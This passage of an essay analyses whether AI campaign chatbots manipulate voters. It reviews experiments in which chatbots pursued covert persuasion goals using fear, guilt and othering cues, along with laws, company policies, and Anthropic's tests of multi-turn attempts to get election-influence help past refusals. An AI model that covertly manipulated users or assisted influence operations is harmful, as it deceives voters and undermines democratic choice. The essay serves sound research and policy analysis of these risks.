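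Guilt is harder to justify than fear, because it is fitting only if someone has done something wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making a person feel guilty about a preference may not be manipulative if the preference is seriously immoral. But this voter is still trying to decide, among other things, whether voting against the cap would be wrong. If she votes no because she honestly believes that the cap would leave too few flats for other people, she has nothing to feel guilty about, even if her neighbour later has to move. She might have reason to feel guilty if she never considered her neighbour.

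Version E also exaggerates her power by having her imagine knowing that she "could have prevented" the loss. One ballot in a city-wide vote will almost certainly not decide the result, and even if it did, half of the tenants who would otherwise have had to leave would still have to. The voter shares responsibility for the outcome with every other voter, which is a good reason to vote carefully but not to feel that she alone will have put her neighbour on the street.

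One of Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion is that people shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share. A chatbot that evokes fear for an elderly neighbour presumably doesn't feel that fear, so the condition has to apply to its sponsor. Campaign staff can meet it if they are afraid for elderly tenants, but not if they chose the neighbour only because she tested better than a young family.

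### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, tested whether Google's chatbot Gemini 3 Pro becomes more persuasive when it uses fear, guilt and similar tactics. Their nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health.

In the public policy experiments, 3,603 people rated their support for a policy, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public places. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

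- People in the control group turned over six cards, which all argued for the same side.
- People in the second group talked with a chatbot that had a covert goal of moving them towards one side. Its instructions told it not to deceive them or make things up.
- People in the third group talked with a chatbot that also had a covert goal, but its instructions told it to use manipulative cues.

The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, pressure to conform, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging another group), making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt their environment, including the news media and the people around them. A language model checked every reply for these cues. It found at least one cue in 30.3 percent of replies from the chatbot told to use them and in 8.8 percent of replies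 from the chatbot that had only a covert goal. Fear, othering and guilt were the most common.

The covert goal alone seems to have led to some of these cues. In a separate test with simulated users, 22.3 percent of replies contained a cue when the chatbot had a covert goal, compared with 1.9 percent when it was told to help the user decide.

Yet the chatbot that used many more cues was not detectably more persuasive about public policy.

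| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved much further towards the side they already favoured | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched to the side they had opposed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Gave part of their bonus to a group on that side | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The first row shows how many people who started out neutral or on the side being promoted moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The second covers people who started on the other side. Both chatbots beat the cards on the first three outcomes, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. The petitions and groups were invented, though participants didn't know that until afterwards.

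This doesn't prove that the cues had no effect. The largest gap between the two chatbots was about 3 percentage points, in the share of people who switched sides, and the data are compatible with a true advantage of up to about 9 points for the chatbot told to use cues. The cues also weren't the only difference between the instructions, since only one chatbot was told not to deceive people.

On other subjects, the chatbot told to use cues did better. Among people who started out neutral or leaning towards the investment fund it promoted, it persuaded 49 percent to put much more into the fund, compared with 42 percent for the other chatbot. It also got 55 percent of people to switch to the dietary supplement it promoted, compared with 41 percent. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinions of them. If that is why the cues worked, they might also work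 on an obscure ballot measure.

People barely seemed to notice the difference. On a five-point scale for balance, they rated the policy chatbot told to use cues 3.50 and the other one 3.70. Their ratings of how helpful and enjoyable the chatbots were differed by only 0.01 points.

The researchers also tested whether people were more likely to change their minds in conversations that contained a particular cue. They left out cues with 150 or fewer observations.

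| Cue in the conversation | Link with changing one's belief |
|---|---|
| Appeals to fear | Less likely |
| Appeals to guilt | Less likely |
| Othering and maligning | More likely |
| Doubt about one's environment | More likely |

People were also less likely to take the action the chatbot was promoting in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. This may be because people resent such appeals, or because the chatbot used them more when people were already resisting. The researchers didn't randomly assign individual cues, so they can't tell these explanations apart. They also tested many combinations of cue and outcome without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be due to chance.

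If the positive links hold up, a campaign would gain more from attacking landlords, or from telling voters not to trust the local newspaper, than from version E's guilt trip. Such attacks may also do more lasting damage, because a voter who no longer trusts the newspaper has lost one way to check the chatbot's claims.

### Whether a cue counter can recognise fitting fear

Counting cues is useful only if the counter can tell a fitting appeal from an unfitting one. The definition of a fear appeal makes this distinction by covering only dangers that the chatbot has exaggerated or invented. To apply this definition to the rent cap, the counter would have to know that 2 in 100 elderly tenants lost their homes last year, which can't be determined from the conversation alone.

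The definition of a guilt appeal includes making someone feel that they would be acting badly by not doing something, whether or not that is true. Telling a man that he will be to blame if he drives home drunk and kills someone would count. Pressure to conform includes pressure to follow the norms of society at large, so reminding people that citizens ought to vote could count too. False urgency is defined as pressing people to act by emphasising a limited timeframe, so even a true warning that voting ends tomorrow could count.

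The counter's accuracy also depends on how clear the case is. It was right 94.8 percent of the time on a set of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but it agreed with human raters only 57.3 percent of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases. On the hard cases, the experts agreed little with either the counter or ordinary raters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.15 with the counter and slightly below zero with ordinary raters.

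The counts are therefore better for comparing chatbots than for judging a single message. The gap between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is unlikely to come from labelling errors alone, and it shows that instructions make a big difference. But we couldn't tell from a count of one fear appeal in version E whether the voter's fear was reasonable. To judge that, a reviewer would have to write down how likely the message made the danger seem and compare it with the city's records.

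### Getting people to act

Campaigns also need people to act on their opinions, and what changes opinions may not get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations averaging seven minutes, AI models tried to get people to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or electoral reform. The models had instructions not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. The researchers counted only people who finished signing on a separate web page, which required a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with people who talked to an AI about a non-political topic.

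In the first experiment, telling the models to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions. But it was no better at getting people to sign, raising signing by about 12 points, compared with about 13 for the other instructions.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, two of which closely resemble version E. "Emotional activation" used vivid images to arouse empathy and outrage, and "anticipated regret" had people imagine how they would feel if they failed to act. Facts about the issue again had a relatively small effect, raising signing by 16.2 points, the least of any strategy. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies did best,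 at 23.7. Emotional activation and anticipated regret each raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, so neither was unusually effective.

The researchers found no sign that the set-ups that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 set-ups in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, though with so few set-ups they could have missed a moderate relationship. The results for factual arguments are stronger evidence that an AI's effect on opinion doesn't predict its effect on action, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random and the pattern appeared in both experiments. For the donation experiment described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had the AI give facts about what a donation achieves.

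Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already had. If someone has long wanted electoral reform and finally signs a petition because a chatbot helped her make a plan, she is acting on her own judgement and has overcome a weakness of will. On Noggle's account, the chatbot's help with planning is therefore not manipulative pressure.

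Leading someone through a series of commitments is more troubling, even if she already supports the cause. The chatbot first gets her to agree that animals shouldn't suffer, then that people should help when they can, and then asks her to sign a petition. By that point, refusing feels like going back on her word, although she never promised to sign anything. If she signs only to avoid that feeling, while thinking the petition is a bad one, she acts against her own judgment. Researchers could find out how often this happens by asking people a week later whether they are glad they signed.

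### Judging version E

On the trickery account, version E is manipulative if it leaves the voter with more fear or guilt than the facts justify and the sponsor knows this or doesn't care. The guilt is almost certainly excessive, because version E presents voting no as a wrong the voter would have to live with. The fear may be excessive too, but the sponsor could correct that by giving the neighbour's actual risk.

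The rational-agency account leads to a similar conclusion. The risk that the voter's neighbour will lose her home is a good reason to support the cap. But a vivid picture of one person can make the voter give that reason too much weight and forget people who will need a flat in five years. If the sponsor is counting on this, version E is manipulative in Massimo Renzo's sense. It is also manipulative in Moti Gorin's sense if the sponsor chose the picture only because it works.

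Under the bypass account, version E is mostly not manipulative, because the campaign is named and the appeal is in plain view. Alan Strudler's condition doesn't apply either if the appeal would still work on a voter who recognised it as a guilt trip. Under Joseph Raz's broader view, version E would count as manipulative, but only if the voter's guilt is unfitting, and that judgement comes from the trickery account.

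The pressure account adds little to the case against a single guilt-inducing message, because the voter can leave. The account matters more if she replies that she has thought about her neighbour and still intends to vote no. A human canvasser would probably apologise and move on, but a chatbot could describe the neighbour in ten more ways without getting tired or embarrassed. The philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that manipulation can work by wearing down people's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their values. A chatbot that kept pressing after her considered answer would be nagging her, even if every message was true.

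A sponsor could keep the neighbour in version E and still respect the voter if the chatbot described what losing a home is like for an elderly tenant, gave the 2 percent and 1 percent figures, and did not suggest that the voter would be to blame. The landlords' association would have to make the same changes if its chatbot asked the voter to picture a young couple sleeping in their car because nobody had built them a flat.

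## Messages tailored to the individual voter

Version F of the rent-cap chatbot campaigns openly and truthfully, but it writes about schools to a mother who rents and about longer tenancies to a retired landlord. It would be odd to call this manipulative in itself, since canvassers have always talked to parents about schools. But neither voter sees the other's message, and a sponsor could send a hundred thousand different messages without reading any of them. Jongepier and Klenk, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, count personalisation among the factors that make online manipulation especially troubling, and write of billboards "that change depending on who's looking at them".

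### From a voter's details to a message

Tailoring has four steps. In the mother's case they might go like this:

1. The campaign gathers what it knows about her. A voter list gives her age and address, and she mentions in the chat that she rents and has two children.
2. The model infers something she hasn't told it, such as that she is afraid of having to move.
3. It selects an argument to suit her, here that smaller rent increases would make it easier to stay near the school.
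4. She reads that argument. She doesn't see the arguments it passed over, or the guess behind its choice.

Inferring what a particular voter believes and wants is the least reliable step in tailoring a message, and a model may not really attempt it. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests that models, like people, may often fall back on rehearsed, general-purpose arguments instead. A campaign that pays for tailoring might then get its standard argument with only superficial changes, such as the name of the voter's street. The paper predicts that properly tailored arguments work best on people who think carefully about what they read. If so, tailoring succeeds at least partly by giving people better reasons.

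### Concerns, values and weaknesses

A campaign can use the same information about a voter in different ways. Suppose a mother writes that she is worried about her children changing schools. A chatbot that explains how a rent cap would limit her next rent increase is answering her concern. Ignoring her concern and reciting figures about the city's housing stock would be less respectful.

Matching a voter's values goes further, because the chatbot starts from what sort of person she is rather than what she asked. A voter who cares most about fairness might read that the rent cap stops landlords from taking advantage of desperate tenants, while one who cares about tradition reads that it keeps old neighbourhoods together. Both could be good reasons. But if the cap would do little for old neighbourhoods, and the chatbot mentions them only because the phrase appeals to the voter who values tradition,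 it is giving her a bad reason.

The third use is to play on a weakness. Joel Rudinow's full definition of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, covers both deception and playing on a supposed weakness. The word "supposed" means that the attempt counts even if the manipulator is wrong about the weakness. If a campaign infers that a woman panics about debt and has its chatbot text her the night before her rent is due, then on Rudinow's view it has tried to manipulate her, even if she is calm about money.

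This definition needs to be clear about what counts as a weakness. The mother's love for her children makes her easier to persuade with an argument about schools, but it also helps her see what is at stake for her in the vote. Panic about debt, by contrast, could make someone accept a bad argument as readily as a good one. Some facts about a person can be used either to inform her or to pressure her. If a tenant is afraid of eviction, a chatbot can tell her exactly what the rent cap would and wouldn't do about it, or it can keep bringing up eviction until she agrees.

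Ignoring people's personal reasons can also be disrespectful. In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall assumes that we keep our political beliefs largely for personal reasons that have little to do with evidence. A man might oppose the cap because all his friends do. A persuader can ignore this reason, address it openly or address it without saying so. Marshall thinks each option is disrespectful unless something justifies it; ignoring the reason, for example, is insensitive. But addressing it openly seems better than the silent inference in version F, because the man can tell the chatbot that it is wrong about him.

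### Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion

Keith Dowding's conditions for democratic persuasion would exclude a lot of tailoring. As Noggle sets them out, there are four:

1. The reasons that convinced the persuader are the reasons the persuader offers.
2. The persuader wants both people to learn the truth or come to an agreement.
3. If the persuader appeals to an emotion, the same thing caused that emotion in the persuader.
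4. The emotions the persuader expresses are genuine.

Noggle illustrates the third condition with a politician who fears immigration because immigrants may become citizens and vote for the other party. If he gets voters to fear immigrants as criminals, he violates the condition because he shares their fear but not their reason for it.

Version F can break the first condition even if all its arguments are sound. Suppose the campaign manager supports the cap because rent increases are forcing poor families out of the city. The argument about schools is close to her own reason. But she has never cared how long a landlord's tenants stay, and that argument played no part in convincing her. She is using it because the retired man might care.

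Some real chatbots do worse on the conditions about emotion. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for transgender rights in terms of each listener's moral values. Its instructions included building understanding through shared values or simulated personal stories. In a sample conversation, it wrote "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness", as though it belonged to the participant's moral community. A sponsor might sincerely hold those values, but the personal stories would still be invented. If a story moves a listener because she thinks it happened to someone, the chatbot has deceived her, even if the cause is good.

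### The coalition reply

A campaign could object that people often support the same policy for different reasons. A tenants' union, a church and a few landlords who are tired of finding new tenants might all back the rent cap. They can legitimately campaign together without pretending to share each other's reasons.

This is a good objection to the first condition as stated. Dowding has since relaxed it, so that the persuader only has to consider the reason suitable, even if it isn't what convinced them. A manager who owns her home can then tell a tenant that the cap would save him money, though it would save her nothing. She still can't use an argument she thinks is bad.

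But the objection applies only to reasons that somebody in the coalition accepts. A language model can produce an argument for a type of voter not represented in the campaign. With version F, perhaps nobody involved has any belief about the argument. For each argument, a sponsor could check whether at least one supporter finds it convincing after thinking it over.

Members of an ordinary coalition also hear one another. If the campaign told tenants that the cap was a first step towards stricter controls, and told landlords that it would settle the matter for good, someone at the first joint meeting would object. Each message might persuade its readers, and a sponsor might find an expert who believes either prediction, but no one could honestly send both. Under Version F, no one would have a chance to notice the contradiction. Opponents would also find it harder to reply, since the landlords'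 association can't answer an argument it has never seen.

In *Power and Persuasion* (2015), Dowding accepts that his original conditions are strict and that perhaps no real discussion fully meets them. He uses them to judge how manipulative a discussion is. By that measure, version F is slightly manipulative when it gives the retired man a good reason that isn't the manager's own, and much more manipulative when it gives him a reason she knows is bad.

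### What the experiments found

Early results conflicted. In 2024 Sandra Matz and colleagues found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones, and Almog Simchon and colleagues found a small advantage for political advertisements matched to personality. But Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no clear advantage for political messages that GPT-4 had tailored to individuals. These studies are now mainly of historical interest because they tested single messages from models several generations old.

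In 2025 Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had people debate online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponents when it had these details, but not clearly so without them. This suggests that tailoring is powerful, but it doesn't establish that the details made the difference, because GPT-4 could have had a similar advantage without them.

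In the much larger British experiments, information about the individual added less than a point. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of that research, reports that additional training, by contrast, made models up to 51 percent more persuasive.

Another experiment kept the facts and claims the same for everyone and varied only how the AI presented them. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) reports that people moved about 2.5 to 4 percentage points towards the opposing view. Tailoring the presentation to their demographic details was not clearly more persuasive.

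Tailoring seems to work better when it addresses the beliefs an opinion rests on. In *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025), Velez, Liu and Clifford used a language model to ask people about a political opinion they held deeply and to identify the belief they described as central to it. Each person was then randomly assigned to read a factual argument against that central belief, a factual argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, and the effects were still present a week later. But the argument against the central belief changed the underlying opinion more, and for longer.

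Suppose a chatbot asks a voter why she opposes a rent cap, and she says it would stop all new building. Evidence that landlords can afford the cap might convince her on that point without changing her vote, so the chatbot would do better to give her evidence about the cap's effect on building. This kind of tailoring is also the easiest to defend, because it responds to the reason she gave.

Crabtree and colleagues tested messages matched to people's values. In November 2024, they randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a conversation with GPT-4o or to no conversation. Everyone had first completed a questionnaire on how much weight they gave to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot used these answers to frame its case for transgender rights, for instance by citing medical organisations to people who valued authority.

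Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth towards transgender people, the increase was about 4 or 5 points. A week later, most of the adjusted estimates were too small to distinguish from zero, though more than half of the participants hadn't returned.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from tailoring, because nobody talked to an untailored chatbot. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this, yet their summary gives moral matching "a key role". Their evidence is that people changed their minds more in conversations that matched their values more closely. That could also happen if people who were already open to the argument said more about their values, giving the chatbot more to match. Moral reframing also did not do well in the British experiments.

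### Why the results disagree

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Matz's findings conflict with those of the British researchers partly because the two groups defined and carried out personalisation differently. Personalisation can mean fitting a message to someone's age, personality, values, or the exact belief behind their opinion. These are very different kinds of information, and age is a poor guide to the others.

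Velez and Liu compared several kinds of tailoring in one experiment, using AI-generated audio advertisements for candidates in a hypothetical election. Advertisements tailored to people's demographics or personality had mixed effects. Advertisements about the issue a person had named as important raised support by over 10 percentage points more than a generic advertisement that had been among the best performers in 2024. That is a large advantage, though opinions of an invented candidate are probably easier to change than opinions of a real one.

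A chatbot given no information about a voter can still read what she types and respond to it. So when researchers compare chatbots with and without a personal profile, they measure what the profile adds to a conversation that already adapts to her. The profile may add little when a chatbot makes dozens of claims, as version B does.

Even accurate tailoring adds little if the standard argument is good. Suppose 30 percent of voters are parents. An argument about savings moves every voter by 6 points, while an argument about schools moves parents by 9 points and everyone else by 2. If a campaign could identify every parent, sending them the school argument instead of the savings argument would raise the average effect by 0.3 × 3, or 0.9 points.

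In practice it will make mistakes. Suppose it recognises 80 percent of the parents and mistakes 10 percent of the other voters for parents. The gain from the parents it recognises is 0.3 × 0.8 × 3, or 0.72 points. The loss from the voters it mistakes for parents, who get an argument that works 4 points less well on them, is 0.7 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.28 points. Tailoring then raises the average by only 0.44 points. If the campaign had no good standard argument, the same guesses would produce a much larger gain.

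### Judging version F

On the rational-agency account, the message to the mother is legitimate. It gives her an accurate reason that bears on her own life, and a helpful person would also pick the relevant reason. She isn't getting the whole case, but she knows that a campaign is writing to her.

The message to the retired man is harder to defend. Suppose he charges $1,500 a month and market rents keep rising by 7 percent a year. With a 4 percent cap, his monthly rent would be $45 below the market in the first year, about $95 below in the second and about $150 below in the third. If the same tenant stayed for all three years, he would lose roughly $3,500. The cap doesn't apply to new tenants, so the longer a tenant stays, the further his rent falls below the market. He would benefit only if the longer stay spared him about two months without a tenant, or if he valued the quiet life more than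 the lost rent.

His tenants would stay longer, but partly because he was charging them less. Version A may leave out opposing arguments but not facts that undermine its own arguments, and the same rule should apply here. If the sponsor knows about the cost and expects him not to work it out, the message is manipulative in Massimo Renzo's sense. Moti Gorin would also call it manipulative if the sponsor picked the argument only because it works on landlords.

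Tailoring is less objectionable under the bypass account. The campaign discloses its name and aim, but not how it chose what to tell her. The mother may assume that everyone is reading about schools and that schools are the main point of the measure. She would be less likely to think so if the chatbot wrote, "We're telling you this because you mentioned your children." If the argument persuades her just as well after that, Alan Strudler's condition doesn't apply. The case is more serious when the campaign has inferred something she never told it and couldn't easily guess it knew, because she then has no way to allow for it.

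On the trickery account, whether each message is manipulative depends partly on what the voter ends up believing. The mother's belief about schools is true. The retired man may conclude that the cap would be good for small landlords on balance, which on these figures is probably false. That would make his message manipulative if the sponsor knows it is misleading or doesn't care whether it is.

Noggle quotes a useful test from the political theorist James Fishkin. A message manipulates someone if it is meant to change her views in a way she wouldn't accept if she thought about it under good conditions. For version F, good conditions would include seeing what the campaign tells everyone else. The mother probably wouldn't mind the message to the landlord, but he might be annoyed to learn that the campaign was promising tenants savings that would come out of his rental income.

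Tailoring its arguments does not by itself make Version F manipulative, but its message to the retired man is manipulative unless the sponsor also mentions the cost or has made an honest mistake. If the sponsor chose arguments by looking for voters' weaknesses, the whole system, including its harmless messages, would be manipulative by Rudinow's definition.

### Whether a small effect excuses it

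It matters whether tailoring by personal profile is manipulative, even though tailoring often adds less than a point to a message's effect. As with version D, a small effect reduces the danger to an election but doesn't excuse an attempt to manipulate voters.

A message can also have a small average effect but a large effect on a few people. If 2 percent of voters panic about debt and a message that exploits this moves each of them by 20 points, the average shift among all voters is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 points. In an experiment, that would look like a minor benefit of personalisation. To detect the larger effect, researchers would have to measure the supposed weakness beforehand and compare people who have it with those who don't.

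The small average gain from tailoring also weakens the campaign's case for secrecy. A campaign that gains half a point from private tailoring would lose little by letting each voter read all the arguments it sends to others.

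## Where laws and company rules draw the line

Whether a campaign may run version F depends on where the vote takes place and whose model it uses. In the European Union, a campaign generally needs a voter's explicit consent before it uses her personal data to target her online, but no general American law requires this. Anthropic used to forbid campaigns from targeting individual voters with its chatbot Claude, but dropped the rule in November 2026.

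Most of these rules forbid something easier to recognise than manipulation, such as hiding a sponsor, faking a candidate's words or passing off an AI as human, so few require anyone to decide what manipulation is. The EU bans manipulative AI, but only where significant harm is likely, which probably excludes most campaigning.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans an AI system when four things are true:

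1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. Someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

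The article combines several accounts of manipulation. Subliminal techniques are the standard example for the strict bypass account, deceptive techniques fit the trickery account, and impairing an informed decision is close to the rational-agency account. The Act's preamble adds that people may be unable to resist a technique even when they are aware of it. This could cover a tool like the biased writing assistant, which changed people's attitudes despite researchers' warnings.

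The ban is narrow because it requires harm. Suppose the remark in version D wins the voter's support for the rent cap. She has suffered a process harm, but Article 5 also requires an outcome harm, and a court could hardly find that a vote for the cap was harmful without deciding that the cap was a bad policy. A chatbot that lied about the date of the vote would be easier to prosecute, because losing the chance to vote harms a voter whichever side she supports.

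A related ban, which also requires significant harm, covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. This resembles Joel Rudinow's idea of playing on a weakness, and the ban might apply to a chatbot that texts a woman in debt the night before her rent is due.

Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban does not cover lawful persuasion that is transparent and respects people's autonomy, so Version A should be safe.

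Other parts of the Act apply regardless of harm. From August 2026, companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Earlier experiments showed that knowing this does little to reduce persuasion. The Act also classes AI intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk", which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were also due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

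### Political advertising in the EU

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is more useful against hidden persuasion. It covers messages designed to influence a vote, however they are delivered and even if a campaign produces them itself, so it probably covers chatbots. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies it as political and names the sponsor. Voters must also be able to find out how much the sponsor paid and whether it targeted them.

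These duties fit the version of the bypass account that objects to hidden aims. Nobody has to prove that a voter was deceived or harmed. If version D's remark counts as political advertising, the missing label is enough to make it illegal.

The regulation also limits online targeting. A campaign may use personal data only if it collected the data from the voter herself and she explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. It may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions. So Version F could not use the age and address on a voter list to choose its message. It's less clear whether a chatbot is "targeting" a mother when it answers a worry about schools she has just typed. That shouldn't count as targeting, because replying to what she wrote is the easiest kind of tailoring to defend.

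Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU when the rules took effect, saying the rules were unworkable. So a regulation meant to expose hidden influence has also removed a good deal of open campaigning, which hurts candidates whom voters don't yet know.

### American law and free speech

More than half of US states have passed laws on deepfakes in elections. A deepfake is a realistic fake image, recording or video, typically of a candidate appearing to say something they never said. Some states ban deepfakes in the weeks before a vote, while others require a label. The trickery account explains these laws well, since a deepfake gives people a false belief. But none of the six chatbots would break them, not even Version C, which can invent a whole city, because none fakes a real person.

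A California law is closer to the case. Since 2019, it has banned using a bot to influence someone's vote while intending to mislead them about whether it is a bot. A clear disclosure is a complete defence. The law covers only large public websites and apps, so it probably doesn't apply to text messages. It also wouldn't stop version D, whose user already knows she is talking to an AI and is mistaken only about whose interests it serves.

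The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far states can restrict deceptive political speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had lied about winning a military medal, and rejected the idea that false statements lose protection merely because they are false. In August 2025, federal judge John Mendez struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes for violating free speech. He also struck down a law requiring large platforms to remove such material, because it conflicted with a federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

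A state law against false claims by campaign chatbots would face the same difficulty as the deepfake ban. A law against "manipulative" political messages would probably face more, because officials, who often have an interest in the result, would have to decide which appeals to fear or guilt were excessive.

Requirements to name a sponsor are legally safer. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for election advertisements in *Citizens United* (2010), although in 1995 it protected a woman's right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax. American lawmakers therefore have the most room to act against version D and very little against version E.

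### What AI companies allow campaigns to do

The First Amendment restricts governments, not companies, so AI developers can forbid political uses that a state could not. They can also change these rules quickly.

Anthropic originally banned all lobbying and campaign content. In 2025 it narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, after users complained that the ban also blocked policy research, civic education and political writing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the next revision, which took effect on 12 November 2026, removed the rule against "personalized vote or campaign targeting".

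Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms that had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company made its rules on such activity more explicit by gathering them into one section, which applies to both political and commercial deception.

Several provisions of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bear on campaign chatbots. Users may not:

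- conceal who sponsors a message intended to influence public opinion
- send voters automated messages at scale that hide their artificial origin
- spread false or misleading information about candidates, parties or policies
- plant material for search engines and AI systems to find if it misrepresents who wrote it
- run a product that uses "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour by impairing people's decisions

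The rule on planted material would still let a campaign expand the policy pages on its own website in the hope that chatbots will repeat them, but it forbids setting up a dozen sites that look independent and all praise the rent cap.

The last rule closely follows the wording of Article 5 but doesn't require significant harm. It could therefore apply to a chatbot that manipulates voters without making anyone worse off. But the policy doesn't define "manipulative", so a sponsor can't tell whether version E is allowed.

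The table applies the EU's advertising rules and Anthropic's policy to the six versions, assuming each also discloses that it is an AI.

| Version | EU political advertising rules | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| A: accurate but one-sided | Allowed with a label | Allowed |
| B: very many claims | Allowed with a label | Allowed |
| C: unchecked false claims | Allowed with a label | Forbidden |
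| D: hidden sponsor | Forbidden without a label | Forbidden |
| E: fear and guilt | Allowed with a label | Unclear |
| F: tailored arguments | Consent needed to target with personal data | Allowed since November 2026 |

OpenAI would forbid all six. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using its products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company also refuses political advertisements. Campaigns may use its tools for work that people direct, such as internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) points out that OpenAI's formal policy is stricter, banning any use for political campaigning.

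OpenAI's rule is easy to apply because it doesn't mention manipulation. Counting the voters a chatbot writes to is much easier than judging whether it makes them feel too guilty. But the rule treats an honest advocate, such as version A, the same as a dishonest one.

OpenAI has a different standard for ChatGPT's own conversations with users. It designs the model not to manipulate users, and not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge them. This standard rules out something close to Breakey's rational manipulation but not an unintended slant, so testing for bias also matters.

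These rules matter less if a campaign can choose another supplier. Bernard reports that Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, while xAI has no clear election policies and its chatbot will endorse candidates. A campaign can also download a model and run it on its own computers, where no company monitors its use.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google's most distinctive rule covers what its models can do. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the protections the company will apply if a model develops them. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm.

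This approach can catch a danger before anyone has misused the model, but it tests for power and harm more than for manipulation. A model could be extremely persuasive because its arguments were excellent, and version E would be just as much of a guilt trip if it rarely worked. In Google DeepMind's own experiments, for example, the chatbot that used far more manipulative cues was not detectably more persuasive about public policy.

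OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its equivalent framework in April 2025 and chose to address it through usage rules and investigations of misuse. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, however, lists harmful manipulation among four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code.

Google has published less about everyday election use. Bernard found that the company's elections page covers search, advertising and YouTube, but not what stops people from creating deceptive material with Gemini.

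### What the compliance tests measured

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of whether a model follows election rules. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of 600 requests. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material, so a model that refused everything would score only 50 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent.

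The models were less reliable at resisting longer attempts at misuse. Anthropic simulated conversations in which someone tried, step by step, to get help with an influence operation, meaning a coordinated effort to sway opinion through fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94 percent of these tests and Sonnet 4.6 in 90 percent. Those scores are good for a single attempt, but if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 46 percent chance (1 − 0.94¹⁰) of succeeding at least once against Opus and a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) against Sonnet. Anthropic also monitors accounts, which should catch some of the people who keep trying.

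Anthropic then tested whether models could run such an operation from start to finish without human prompting. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards in place, but when the safeguards were removed, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

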